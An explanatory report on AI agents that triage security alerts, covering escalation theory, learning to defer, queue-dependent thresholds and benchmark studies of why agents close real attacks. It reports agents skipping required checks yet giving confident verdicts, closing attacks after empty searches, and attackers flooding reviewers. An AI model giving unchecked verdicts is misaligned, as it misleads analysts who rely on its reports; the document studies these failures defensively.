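# When AI agents in security operations should escalate to people, and how their learning can be governed

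## Alerts, agents and the decisions they share with analysts

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its daily work is investigating alerts, which detection tools send when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but each must be investigated to find out. Security companies and researchers now assign part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that choose their own queries and tool calls. The agent reaches a verdict of benign or malicious, then closes the alert, passes it to a human analyst or, if its owners allow it, acts on the affected system.

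Such an agent saves labor only if people don't repeat its work, so a SOC that uses one must determine which decisions the agent should escalate to analysts and what it may learn from. Some products store analysts' corrections and apply them to later alerts, so a bad correction affects those alerts too.

### One login, from detection rule to response

Suppose an employee's account signs in to Microsoft 365 from Norway and, a few minutes later, from Brazil. The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this case, *M365 Identity Login from Impossible Travel Location*. Every five minutes, the rule searches the last fifteen minutes of audit logs for successful logins to one account from two countries. It excludes three applications and six types of login request, presumably because they cause false alarms. A match produces a medium-severity alert.

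The rule runs on a SIEM (security information and event management platform). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software that collects, centralizes and analyzes log data from across a network. The person or agent who handles the alert then queries the same logs in the SIEM to find out what else the account did.

The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or escalate it to someone who will examine it more closely. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual staffing, in which tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 investigates those that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for hidden threats.

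Most explanations for the Brazilian login are harmless. The employee may be traveling, using a phone, or using a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky sign-ins tells the analyst to compare the login's application, device, location, and network address with the user's history. A large download of files from the new location would strongly suggest a compromise. The analyst can also ask the employee, though the guide warns that an attacker may already control the email or chat account used to ask.

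If the login belongs to an attacker, the SOC moves to containment, meaning action to limit the attack. An administrator can reset the password, which ends the account's current sessions, or block the account and revoke its access tokens. For an infected laptop, containment means disconnecting it from the network.

### How an agent differs from a playbook

SOCs automated parts of this long before language models. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs playbooks that specify in advance some of the actions to take after a given event. A playbook for the login might check the network address against the company's VPN list and revoke the account's sessions if the address isn't listed. It performs the same checks in the same order, regardless of the first result.

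An agent chooses its next step in light of the last result. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple one that shows the mechanism. The starting point was an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", plus half an hour of logs from a web server. A standard query first counted the events and listed the busiest addresses. The investigation then ran in a loop:

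1. A language model read the alert and the overview and chose up to four queries from a prepared set. It could write one more query of its own, and it had to define a text search over the remaining logs.
2. A second call to the model condensed the results into a summary.
3. A third call, working from the summary alone, returned one of four answers: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation.
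4. The last of those answers sent the case back to the first step, and the loop could run at most twice.

The models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it, although the test used only two windows of logs from one server. The third step is an obvious weak point, because any fact left out of the summary cannot affect the verdict.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between agents and older automation. Earlier systems may weigh a lot of context, but a fixed procedure determines what they examine, and they do not look for more evidence when they have too little. An agent can, but it can also skip a check that a playbook would always have run, and two runs on the same alert may search different things. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell what the agent examined.

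### Closing, escalating and acting

When the SOC configures the agent, it chooses what the agent does after each verdict, including "benign" and "uncertain". Broadly, the agent may close the alert, escalate it, or act on a system.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which works inside the company's Defender security product, can close or escalate alerts without human approval. It resolves those it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst. For emails that employees report as suspicious, Microsoft passes the agent's verdict to another feature, which searches for similar threats and proposes remedies for analysts to approve. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organizations, so the agent mostly closes alerts.

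People discover mistakes in these decisions in different ways. An analyst who receives a needless escalation soon finds that nothing was wrong. Each one wastes time, and many of them tire analysts, who then start to miss real attacks or respond to them late. People notice a needless containment even sooner, because the employee cannot log in and calls the help desk. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on SOAR warns of this failure, in which a badly configured platform mistakes ordinary behavior for an incident and isolates it, disrupting the service.

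Containment can also come too late. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes an attack on the outsourcing company Capita in March 2023. A high-priority alert came within 10 minutes of the breach, and some automated action followed immediately. But Capita did not quarantine the infected device for another 58 hours, and the attacker used that time to exploit its systems.

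Users don't call the help desk when an alert is wrongly closed. As Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues while the records show the case as handled. The SOC learns the truth only about cases that a person reviews, a problem called selective feedback. Otherwise, it has to learn of the mistake from outside the triage process, perhaps through a later alert or an outside party. In the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, victims first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. The median time from intrusion to detection was 14 days. These figures do not show how many of the intrusions had set off an alert that somebody closed, but they give an idea of how long such an error can go unnoticed.

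### What a learning loop can change

A learning loop is any process by which past outcomes or analysts' corrections change what an agent does next. The change can land in several places:

- Stored cases: the agent retrieves earlier alerts and their outcomes, and weighs the new login from Brazil against the last one.
- Instructions: Microsoft's triage agent turns an analyst's plain-language correction of an email verdict into a written "lesson", which then counts as evidence when a similar email arrives.
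- Thresholds: the SOC raises or lowers the score at which an alert goes to a person.
- Detection rules: Elastic suggests considering an exception for the user or the application once a login proves legitimate, after which matching logins raise no alert at all.
- Model weights: a developer retrains the model on past verdicts and so alters the numbers inside it that determine its output.

Lessons, exceptions and changes to a model's weights differ in how easily anyone can undo them. An administrator can read a lesson or an exception, see that it is wrong and delete it. The practical remedy for a bad change to the weights is to go back to the earlier model, because nobody can read the change in that way.

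The login shows how wrongly closing one alert can suppress later ones. Microsoft's sign-in tool offers two ways to clear a risky login. "Dismiss" is for a risk that was real but harmless, such as an authorized penetration test, and similar logins stay under evaluation. "Confirm safe" is for a false alarm, and similar logins should then no longer count as risky. Suppose the login came from an attacker, but the analyst knew the employee had recently been in Brazil and confirmed it as safe. The attacker's next login may then raise no alert, and without one to triage, the team loses the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

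### Seeing and correcting the system

A system that changes in these ways needs to be observable and controllable. It is observable if people can detect its errors and changes in behavior from what it records. It is controllable if people can limit, correct or stop it, or return it to an earlier state, in time to matter.

Keeping a lot of records does not make a system observable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, notes that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, which are often repetitive and hard to get a meaningful signal from. The log of a wrongful closure also looks much like the log of a correct one, with queries, results and a well-argued verdict. Microsoft lists daily activity and average time to triage among the measures on its agent's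 performance page, and both could hold steady while the agent closed alerts about real attacks.

The same guidance recommends versioning and rollback, so that operators can return an agent to a version known to behave well. Administrators of Microsoft's agent can pause it, reject a single lesson, or remove the agent and everything it has learned. But rejecting a lesson changes only future decisions, so someone still has to review the alerts that the agent closed while the lesson was in force.

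People can step in before, during or after the agent's work, and the guidance recommends all three. The agent can propose each action and wait for an analyst to approve it. A person can also watch the agent work and intervene when needed; Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) describes authorized staff who monitor a system in real time, adjust its actions, and pause or stop it if risks emerge. Afterwards, a person can review finished cases and reverse any mistakes.

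Which of them fits depends on the decision. Approval suits blocking an account, which is fairly rare and disrupts someone's work, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends it for high-impact actions. Requiring approval for every closure would defeat the purpose, because analysts would be back to looking at every alert. They might also look less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Supervision works only if the supervisor can keep up, and according to the joint guidance, agents can outpace human monitoring. Review afterwards suits actions that can be reversed, such as blocking an account, which a SOC can undo in a minute. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, files may leave the network in the two weeks before a reviewer reopens it, and the SOC cannot retrieve them.

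### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 alerts, of which 20 come from attacks, and an invented agent that sorts them like this:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 34 | 946 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Tsegai and colleagues define the measures that matter for triage. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the agent closes, in this example 4 of 20, or 20%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are attacks, 16 of 50, or 32%. Investigation load is the share of all alerts that go to analysts, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Negative predictive value is the share of closures that are correct, 946 of 950, or 99.6%.

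The agent's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are right, is 962 of 1,000, or 96.2%. A script that closed every alert would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because it would be right about all 980 harmless alerts. Its investigation load would be zero, but it would miss all 20 attacks.

The share of correct closures can also make a poor agent look good. The script gets 98% on that measure as well. If the agent missed 10 attacks instead of 4, its false-negative rate would rise from 20% to 50%, but its share of correct closures would fall only from 99.6% to 99.0%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.0% for an agent that misses half the attacks. An evaluation has to report load and the false-negative rate together, because an agent can always improve one at the expense of the other by escalating more or less.

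Two attacks in a hundred alerts is also a high rate. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts contain 10 attacks, and closing every alert would be 99.99% accurate. An agent with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the one in the table would escalate 8 of the attacks along with roughly 3,470 harmless alerts, and its precision would fall from 32% to about 0.2%.

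All of these figures leave out attacks that never set off a detection rule. Three of them, the false-negative rate, the share of correct closures and plain accuracy, also depend on the number in the table's upper middle cell, the 4 attacks among the closed alerts. Benchmark builders know that number because they labeled every alert in advance, but analysts in a working SOC don't know it unless someone reviews the closed alerts.

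## What theory says about when to escalate

The basic rule is that an agent should escalate an alert when the expected harm from its own error exceeds the burden of a review. The expected harm is the chance that the verdict is wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong verdict would do. Suppose a SOC rates the burden of a review at 10 and the harm of a wrong verdict at 200, in whatever unit it prefers. A verdict with an 8% chance of being wrong then has an expected harm of 16, so an analyst should review it. At a 4% chance the expected harm is 8, and the agent should decide alone.

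*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces research on the choice between deciding and escalating to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may refuse to answer. If an error costs 1 and a refusal always costs c, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. With the costs above, c is 10/200, or 0.05, so the agent needs to be at least 95% confident to decide alone.

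A rule for triage has to reflect that a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) states the rule in terms of p, the probability that an alert comes from an attack. Closing the alert does p × C_FN harm on average, where C_FN is the harm from a missed attack. Escalating it does (1 − p) × C_FP harm on average, where C_FP is the harm from a false alarm. Escalating is therefore the better choice once p exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, that threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the agent should escalate even an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless.

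The decision to escalate depends heavily on the cost ratio, which is hard to estimate. In the large SOC mentioned earlier, about 0.01% of alerts came from true attacks. An alert with that 1-in-10,000 chance is worth reviewing if a missed attack costs at least about 10,000 times as much as reviewing a false alarm. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM report that put the average cost of a data breach at $4.88 million. If reviewing a false alarm costs $20 and every missed attack led to such a breach, the ratio would be 244,000, and analysts should look at every alert. If only one in a hundred missed attacks led to such a breach, the ratio would be 2,440, and the agent could close an average alert without asking anyone.

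### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats a request for help as a fixed expense that always buys the right answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the person who receives the case makes mistakes too, and makes more of them on some cases than on others. They proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a case on by taking account of how well the person would handle it. (Theorists say "defer" where a SOC says "escalate".)

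Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a rare type without pigment. Under the older rule, the model should pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at that type, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The same can happen in a SOC at night, when the agent is unsure about an alert from an unfamiliar cloud service and the only analyst on shift has never used that service.

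To take account of this, Madras and colleagues trained the model on the errors of the whole system, counting the model's loss on cases it decides and the person's loss on cases it passes to the person. They also proved that learning to defer reduces to the older rule, with a fixed penalty for asking, when the person has the same expected loss on every case, for instance because the person is never wrong. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, one made accurate by extra information, one biased and one inconsistent. Deferral improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system even with the biased and inconsistent ones.

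Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best possible rule for the case where all errors are equally bad and asking a person has no downside. The model should pass a case on when the person's chance of being right, given what the model can see, is at least as high as its own. For example, a model that is 85% sure should pass the case to someone who is right on 90% of similar cases, but not to someone who is right on 80%.

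Training a model to follow this rule by directly minimizing the number of errors is computationally hard. Developers instead minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and hope that it leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag devised a surrogate loss that is consistent, meaning that its minimum over all possible models gives exactly the best rule. Their method adds one output, "defer", to the model's ordinary answers. The loss rewards the true answer on every training case, but rewards "defer" only on cases that the person got right.

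Training a classifier together with its deferral rule can work better than adding a confidence threshold to a finished model. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, an expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and classifies neither well. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn to classify the smaller one well. A SOC that buys a finished agent cannot retrain it this way, so the SOC can only learn a rule for when to escalate.

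Even that requires data that a SOC may not have. The method needs both the true answer and the person's answer for each case, but in a SOC the analyst's finding is often the only record of the truth. If a developer uses that finding as both answers, the analyst appears never to be wrong. By the theorem of Madras and colleagues, the method then reduces to applying a fixed penalty for asking, and it loses the advantage it was designed to provide.

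Later work allowed for several experts and strengthened the guarantees. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) points out that the early surrogate losses lack realizable consistency. Training with them may fail to find a model and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when the family being trained contains such a pair. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a SOC's situation by assigning fraud alerts to reviewers who can each handle only a limited number of cases.

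### How a queue changes the threshold

Analysts' time is limited, so an escalated alert may wait, and it delays the alerts behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds this delay to the cost rule. In each round of the paper's setup, a case may arrive, and a language model returns an answer with a confidence level. One way to obtain the level is to ask the model the same question 20 times and count how many answers agree. Each level has its own accuracy, the share of answers at that level that are right.

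The system sees the confidence level and the length of the queue. It either accepts the answer or sends the case to the queue, where experts always find the right answer. The cost of a round has three parts:

- a holding cost for every case already in the queue;
- a review cost, if the system escalates the new case;
- an error cost, c_e, if the system accepts a wrong answer.

The best policy compares the expected cost of an error with M, the marginal cost of escalating. M consists of the review cost plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue one case longer. The system should escalate a case when the accuracy of its confidence level is below

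1 − M/c_e.

Suppose the error cost is 200, the review cost is 10 and the holding cost is 0.5 per case per round. The experts have a 0.5 probability of finishing a case in any round, so each case takes two rounds on average. In the final round, no new cases will arrive, so escalating a case adds only the cost of its review and its own wait. If nine cases are already waiting, the new one leaves the queue after 20 rounds on average. Because the experts can work before the first holding charge, the new case is charged an average of 19 times, for a total of 9.5. If the queue is empty, it is charged once on average, for a total of 0.5.

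| | Empty queue | Nine cases waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Review cost | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Marginal cost of escalating, M | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Accuracy threshold, 1 − M/200 | 0.9475 | 0.9025 |
| Expected error cost of a 92%-accurate verdict | 16 | 16 |
| Decision | Escalate | Accept |

The system therefore treats the same verdict differently depending on how busy the experts are. Saketos and colleagues prove that the threshold never rises as the queue grows and is highest in the final round with an empty queue, so in this example it never exceeds 0.9475. In earlier rounds, a new case can also delay cases that have not yet arrived.

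In their simulations, raising the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5, with an error cost of 2, reduced the share of cases escalated from about 50% to 23% and the average queue from 2.8 cases to 0.2. The accuracy of the final answers also fell, from 91% to 81%. A SOC that assigns a high holding cost to waiting cases is in effect choosing to let more of the agent's errors through.

### Learning from reviewed cases alone

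The threshold is useful only if the SOC knows how accurate the agent is at each confidence level. The SOC doesn't know this at the start, and selective feedback makes it hard to learn. Even for escalated cases, the SOC learns the truth only after they have passed through the queue.

The obvious method, comparing the agent's average accuracy so far at each level with the threshold, can fail after a single case. Suppose the agent's verdicts at some level are right 80% of the time and the threshold is 0.9475, so the system should escalate all of them. There is an 80% chance that the first one an analyst reviews is right. If it is, the average becomes 100% and the system stops escalating verdicts at that level. It then gets no more feedback about them and keeps accepting them, although one in five is wrong.

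False confidence persists because it stops the escalations whose reviews would correct it, whereas an average that is too low leads to more escalations, and the reviews then correct it.

Saketos and colleagues observed this when they tested a system that used plain averages, running it 100 times on each set of questions. Runs that escalated less had higher extra costs, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.85. On one set of mathematics problems, the extra cost over a run ranged from 11 to 10,658, although the runs differed only by chance.

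Their remedy, an algorithm called KL-PBD, replaces the average with a cautious estimate, the lower end of a confidence interval. After N reviews at a level, it takes the lowest accuracy q that satisfies

N × kl(average, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the total number of rounds and kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. With no reviews, the estimate is zero. With few reviews, it stays low and the system keeps escalating, unless the queue makes this too expensive. More reviews bring the estimate closer to the average.

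The formula requires a lot of evidence, so one lucky verdict can no longer end the reviews. In a run of 100,000 rounds, five correct verdicts out of five give an estimate of only 6%, and a hundred out of a hundred give 87%. To pass the threshold of 0.9475, the agent needs 259 correct verdicts with no errors.

The guarantees for KL-PBD limit its regret, the extra loss compared with a policy given every confidence level's accuracy from the start. If all the accuracies lie clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the extra loss per case soon becomes very small. Regret is larger when there are more confidence levels or when an accuracy lies close to a threshold. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds times the number of levels. Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better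 in general.

A policy can have low regret and still make many errors. With a review cost of 3 and an error cost of 2, the best policy was never to ask for help. KL-PBD then had zero regret, but 32% of the answers were wrong.

In the tests, small Qwen language models answered mathematics problems and medical multiple-choice questions. None of the tests used security alerts. The simulation drew 100,000 questions at random from each set. It assigned a penalty of 1 to each error, 0.25 to each review and 0.03 to each round of waiting. The table gives the regret in two of the tests, so a value of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers.

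| Method | Medical questions (MedMCQA), 4-billion-parameter model | School mathematics (GSM8K), 0.6-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 288 |
| Plain averages | 2,237 | 1,468 |
| Stated confidence taken at face value | 2,579 | 146 |
| Cautious estimate that ignores the queue | 7,610 | 4,655 |

On the mathematics problems, the small model's confidence was close to its real accuracy, and the simpler approach of trusting it cost less than using reviews to check it. On the medical questions, the confidence was misleading, and trusting it cost about 26 times as much as KL-PBD did. A SOC cannot know whether its model's confidence is reliable until people have reviewed a fair number of cases.

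### Learning to escalate security alerts

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built a system that learns from analysts' feedback on alerts. They call it L2DHF, for learning to defer with human feedback. It gives each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal, in three steps:

1. Four conventional classifiers together assign a priority.
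2. The system compares the alert with a store of alerts that an analyst has already checked. If the features match, the analyst's earlier priority applies and the alert goes no further.
3. For every other alert, a second model either accepts the classifiers' priority or sends the alert to the analyst.

The second model learns from rewards. It loses 5 points when it sends an alert for review and the priority was already right. When the priority was wrong, it gains 9 points for an alert that proves to be critical, and fewer for lower priorities, down to 1 point for a normal one. It gets nothing for accepting a priority, because nobody knows whether the priority was right without a review.

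Under these rewards, if each alert is considered on its own, a critical alert is worth escalating only when the chance that its priority is wrong exceeds 5/14, or 36%. This allows more uncertainty before escalation than the 9% threshold that applies when a missed escalation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary one. Jalalvand and colleagues describe the reward values as adjustable and did not tune them.

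The test of L2DHF used two public sets of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, and simulated twelve weeks with about 400 alerts an hour. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour to review alerts. L2DHF was compared with a simpler rule that escalated an alert whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. The table shows how often each method gave the right priority to the critical alerts it processed.

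| Critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Simpler rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| L2DHF | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share that L2DHF processed | 99.7% | 63% |

The perfect score covers only the alerts that L2DHF processed, and the last row shows how many those were. On CICIDS2017, the second model sent so many alerts to the analyst that time ran out, and L2DHF processed only 10% of all alerts and 63% of the critical ones. The rest kept the classifiers' priority, which was right 62% of the time. Overall, about 86% of critical alerts received the right priority, which is still a large gain over the simpler rule. In a comparison on equal shares of alerts from the same data, L2DHF labeled 3 attacks as normal, while the simpler rule mislabeled 2,816.

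The abstract also reports a 37% cut in escalations, which is L2DHF's drop over time on UNSW-NB15, from an average of 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. On CICIDS2017, the average stayed at 13 throughout. The simpler rule escalated fewer alerts than L2DHF on UNSW-NB15, but its results were worse.

The treatment of normal alerts is less reassuring. On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers never mistook an attack for normal traffic or the reverse, so Jalalvand and colleagues exempted normal alerts from the third step, which left the analyst more time for the others. They suggest doing the same on CICIDS2017. But a working SOC could exempt only the alerts its classifiers labeled normal, and those include the attacks the classifiers missed. In the comparison on CICIDS2017, the classifiers alone labeled 3,007 attacks as normal.

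The largest caveat is that the simulation replaced the analyst with the true labels from the data. This simulated analyst never errs or tires and always takes the allotted number of minutes. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes, and that L2DHF would store a wrong priority with no way to revise it. In the second step, L2DHF would apply that priority to every matching alert. They suggest having several analysts check an alert before the system stores it, or having experts audit the store.

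Ndichu and colleagues rank results on public benchmarks below evidence from working SOCs, which they found in only a small part of the 87 core studies in their survey. L2DHF shows that a system can learn when to escalate alerts if the feedback is always right. It has not been tested with feedback that contains analysts' errors.

### How well the assumptions fit a SOC

Saketos and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that reviewers are right 95% of the time and their errors cost as much as the agent's. Escalating a 92%-accurate verdict then lowers the chance of an error by three percentage points, which saves 6 on average if an error costs 200. Escalating costs 10.5 even with an empty queue, so the agent should now accept the verdict. The accuracy threshold falls from 0.9475 to 0.8975.

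Reviewers' errors also distort what the system learns. An analyst who has read the agent's verdict may just agree with it. If the agent is right 80% of the time and analysts notice only half of its mistakes, the reviews will show an accuracy of 90%. KL-PBD does not protect against this, because its caution depends on the number of reviews and it assumes the reviews are correct.

Another assumption is that the agent's accuracy at each confidence level stays constant. Attackers have a strong incentive to lower it by finding activity that the agent confidently judges benign and repeating it. Once enough reviews have confirmed the agent's verdicts at a given level, KL-PBD stops requesting reviews there, so its estimate doesn't change however bad the later verdicts are. The SOC would need to keep reviewing a random sample of accepted verdicts, whatever the algorithm recommends.

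The model also uses a single error cost, although wrongly closing an alert and wrongly blocking an account do different amounts of harm. A SOC could calculate a separate threshold for each, but for blocking an account it would also have to include the harm from acting late. The holding cost has a similar flaw, because a false alarm does little harm while it waits, but a real attack continues, as it did at Capita.

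Using separate thresholds also makes clear that closures need to be extremely accurate. If a missed attack costs 10,000 times as much as a review, the threshold for closing an alert is 0.9999, even before counting any cost of waiting. By KL-PBD's formula, the agent would need about 140,000 correct closures in a row at one confidence level to pass that threshold, which is more than the 100,000 cases in the tests. A SOC with that cost ratio would have to review nearly everything or accept closures on weaker evidence than the algorithm requires.

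The agent's own confidence could replace all these reviews only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Agreement between repeated answers is a common measure of confidence, but it can be misleading. In tests by Saketos and colleagues, when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy barely varied with the number of matching answers. Repeated investigations of an alert could also agree because they all use the same evidence, including anything an attacker had planted there.

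Developers can correct miscalibrated confidence after training by fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for two conventional classifiers on UNSW-NB15. They report that calibrated confidence with a threshold of 0.09 cut the cost of errors by orders of magnitude, compared with uncalibrated confidence and a threshold of 0.7. This is weak evidence for calibration because the thresholds also differ, and a threshold of 0.7 is bound to miss more attacks. No analysts took part. A safety rule also escalates alerts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but it never changes a decision because those alerts are already above the 0.09 threshold.

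A long queue creates a different danger, because every case that joins it lowers the threshold, by half a percentage point in the worked example. With 100 cases waiting, the threshold is 0.4475, so the system will accept some verdicts that are more likely wrong than right. With 190 waiting, it escalates nothing. Saketos and colleagues also give the queue a maximum length, and when it is full the system has to accept every verdict. This is sensible for ordinary congestion, because a review that comes too late is of little use.

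An attacker can create the congestion deliberately by setting off hundreds of harmless alerts and starting the real attack once the analysts are busy. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, warn that deferral systems are usually designed for clean inputs, although an adversary can manipulate the inputs to misdirect cases or overload reviewers. A SOC could reserve some of its analysts' time for the most serious alerts, so that a flood of minor ones cannot use it up. It could also leave the surplus alerts open and mark them as unreviewed, so that nobody mistakes them for alerts the agent had good reason to close. The model doesn't include this option, and the surplus alerts would still have to wait.

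## Benchmark experiments on why agents close real attacks

The cost rules take the agent's error rate as given, without explaining what causes the errors. Studying the causes requires alerts whose origins are already known and a record of everything the agent looked up before its verdict. Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark with both, ALERT-BENCH, and used it to compare five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning. Each closed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from attacks.

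### A replayed attack with known answers

ALERT-BENCH uses public recordings of company networks under staged attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of these recordings through a working SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts. The recordings mark which events belong to the attack, so the researchers could label every alert and hide the labels from the agents. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

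An investigation starts with only one alert as evidence. The agent can search for related alerts, look up events involving a user name or network address, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It decides what to search for and when to stop, then must either close or escalate the alert.

All five methods used the same tools and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives its verdict in one pass.
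- ReAct, short for "reason and act", makes up to five searches and chooses each one in light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations separately and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticizes its own verdict and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and then revises it.

Each method investigated every alert once, for a total of 6,235 investigations. Tsegai and colleagues published some of the rates below, and the others can be calculated from their counts and scores.

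| Method | False-negative rate | Investigation load |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| Self-Refine | 51.1% | 14.0% |
| ReAct | 51.6% | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| CoVe | 70.2% | 10.9% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best. It missed 91 attacks, while CoVe missed 158 despite processing more than six times as much text per alert.

Even so, most of Direct-Prompt's closures were correct. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 0.744. The formula is

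F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

Direct-Prompt caught 134 attacks and missed 91, so its score of 0.744 implies only about one false alarm. It therefore closed about 1,021 harmless alerts along with the 91 attacks, which means about 92% of its 1,112 closures were correct. In a working SOC, where attacks are much rarer, the share of correct closures would be even closer to 100%.

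### Empty searches as reassurance

The investigation records show that ReAct closed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned something and 98.6% (69 of 70) when none did. After finding nothing, Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% of attacks, and each of the other four methods closed at least 88%.

An empty search is weak evidence that an alert is harmless. An agent that looks for file downloads under the wrong user name will find none, even if an attacker downloaded some. None of the five methods checked whether the agent had searched enough of the relevant logs before it closed an alert.

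Most alerts are harmless, so closing an alert after a search that finds nothing is usually correct. Across the five methods, investigations that found nothing ended in 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones. Those 211 make up about a third of all missed attacks.

Searching more did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. This doesn't prove that the empty results caused the closures, since an attack that leaves few traces is harder to recognize in any case. But a comparison with Direct-Prompt supports that explanation. On the 120 attack alerts for which both methods found records, they performed similarly, with Direct-Prompt escalating 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct more often found no records, which helps explain why it did worse overall.

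A closed alert may not be reviewed again, so an agent should have more evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it. In the experiment, the agents made about the same number of searches before either decision, but for four of the five methods, fewer of those searches succeeded before a closure. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

Some agents skip the search altogether. Elastic tested models for its security agent and found that some declared a file malicious or harmless without looking it up in VirusTotal, a service that reports many antivirus engines' verdicts on a file. Elastic's graders therefore read the log of tool calls as well as the answer. If the agent skipped a required check, its answer scores at most 6 out of 10, however plausible it sounds. A SOC could apply a stricter rule and reject any closure that relies on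 a check missing from the log.

### Reviewing a verdict in the same context

Self-Refine and CoVe both review the verdict before making it final, and both introduced more errors than they fixed. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, fixing 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe fixed 25 wrong verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong.

The two self-review methods erred in different directions. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe changed 79 escalations to closures, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. A SOC therefore could not correct for self-review by assuming that it always makes an agent too cautious, or always too lax.

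In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records and had only reread the same evidence and its own earlier reasoning.

Self-criticism appears more useful in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about eight attacks on a fictional company. The agent searches 57 tables of logs and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and less for partial progress. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o averaged 0.273 on its first attempt. When it could criticize its failures and try again, up to three attempts in all, its average rose to 0.505.

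But the agent got another attempt only because the benchmark had marked its last one as failed. Retrying without self-criticism raised the average to 0.473. Under another set of instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.563 whether or not it used self-criticism. Most of the gain therefore came from feedback on which answers were wrong, which an agent in a SOC doesn't have when it closes an alert.

### How AIDA decides

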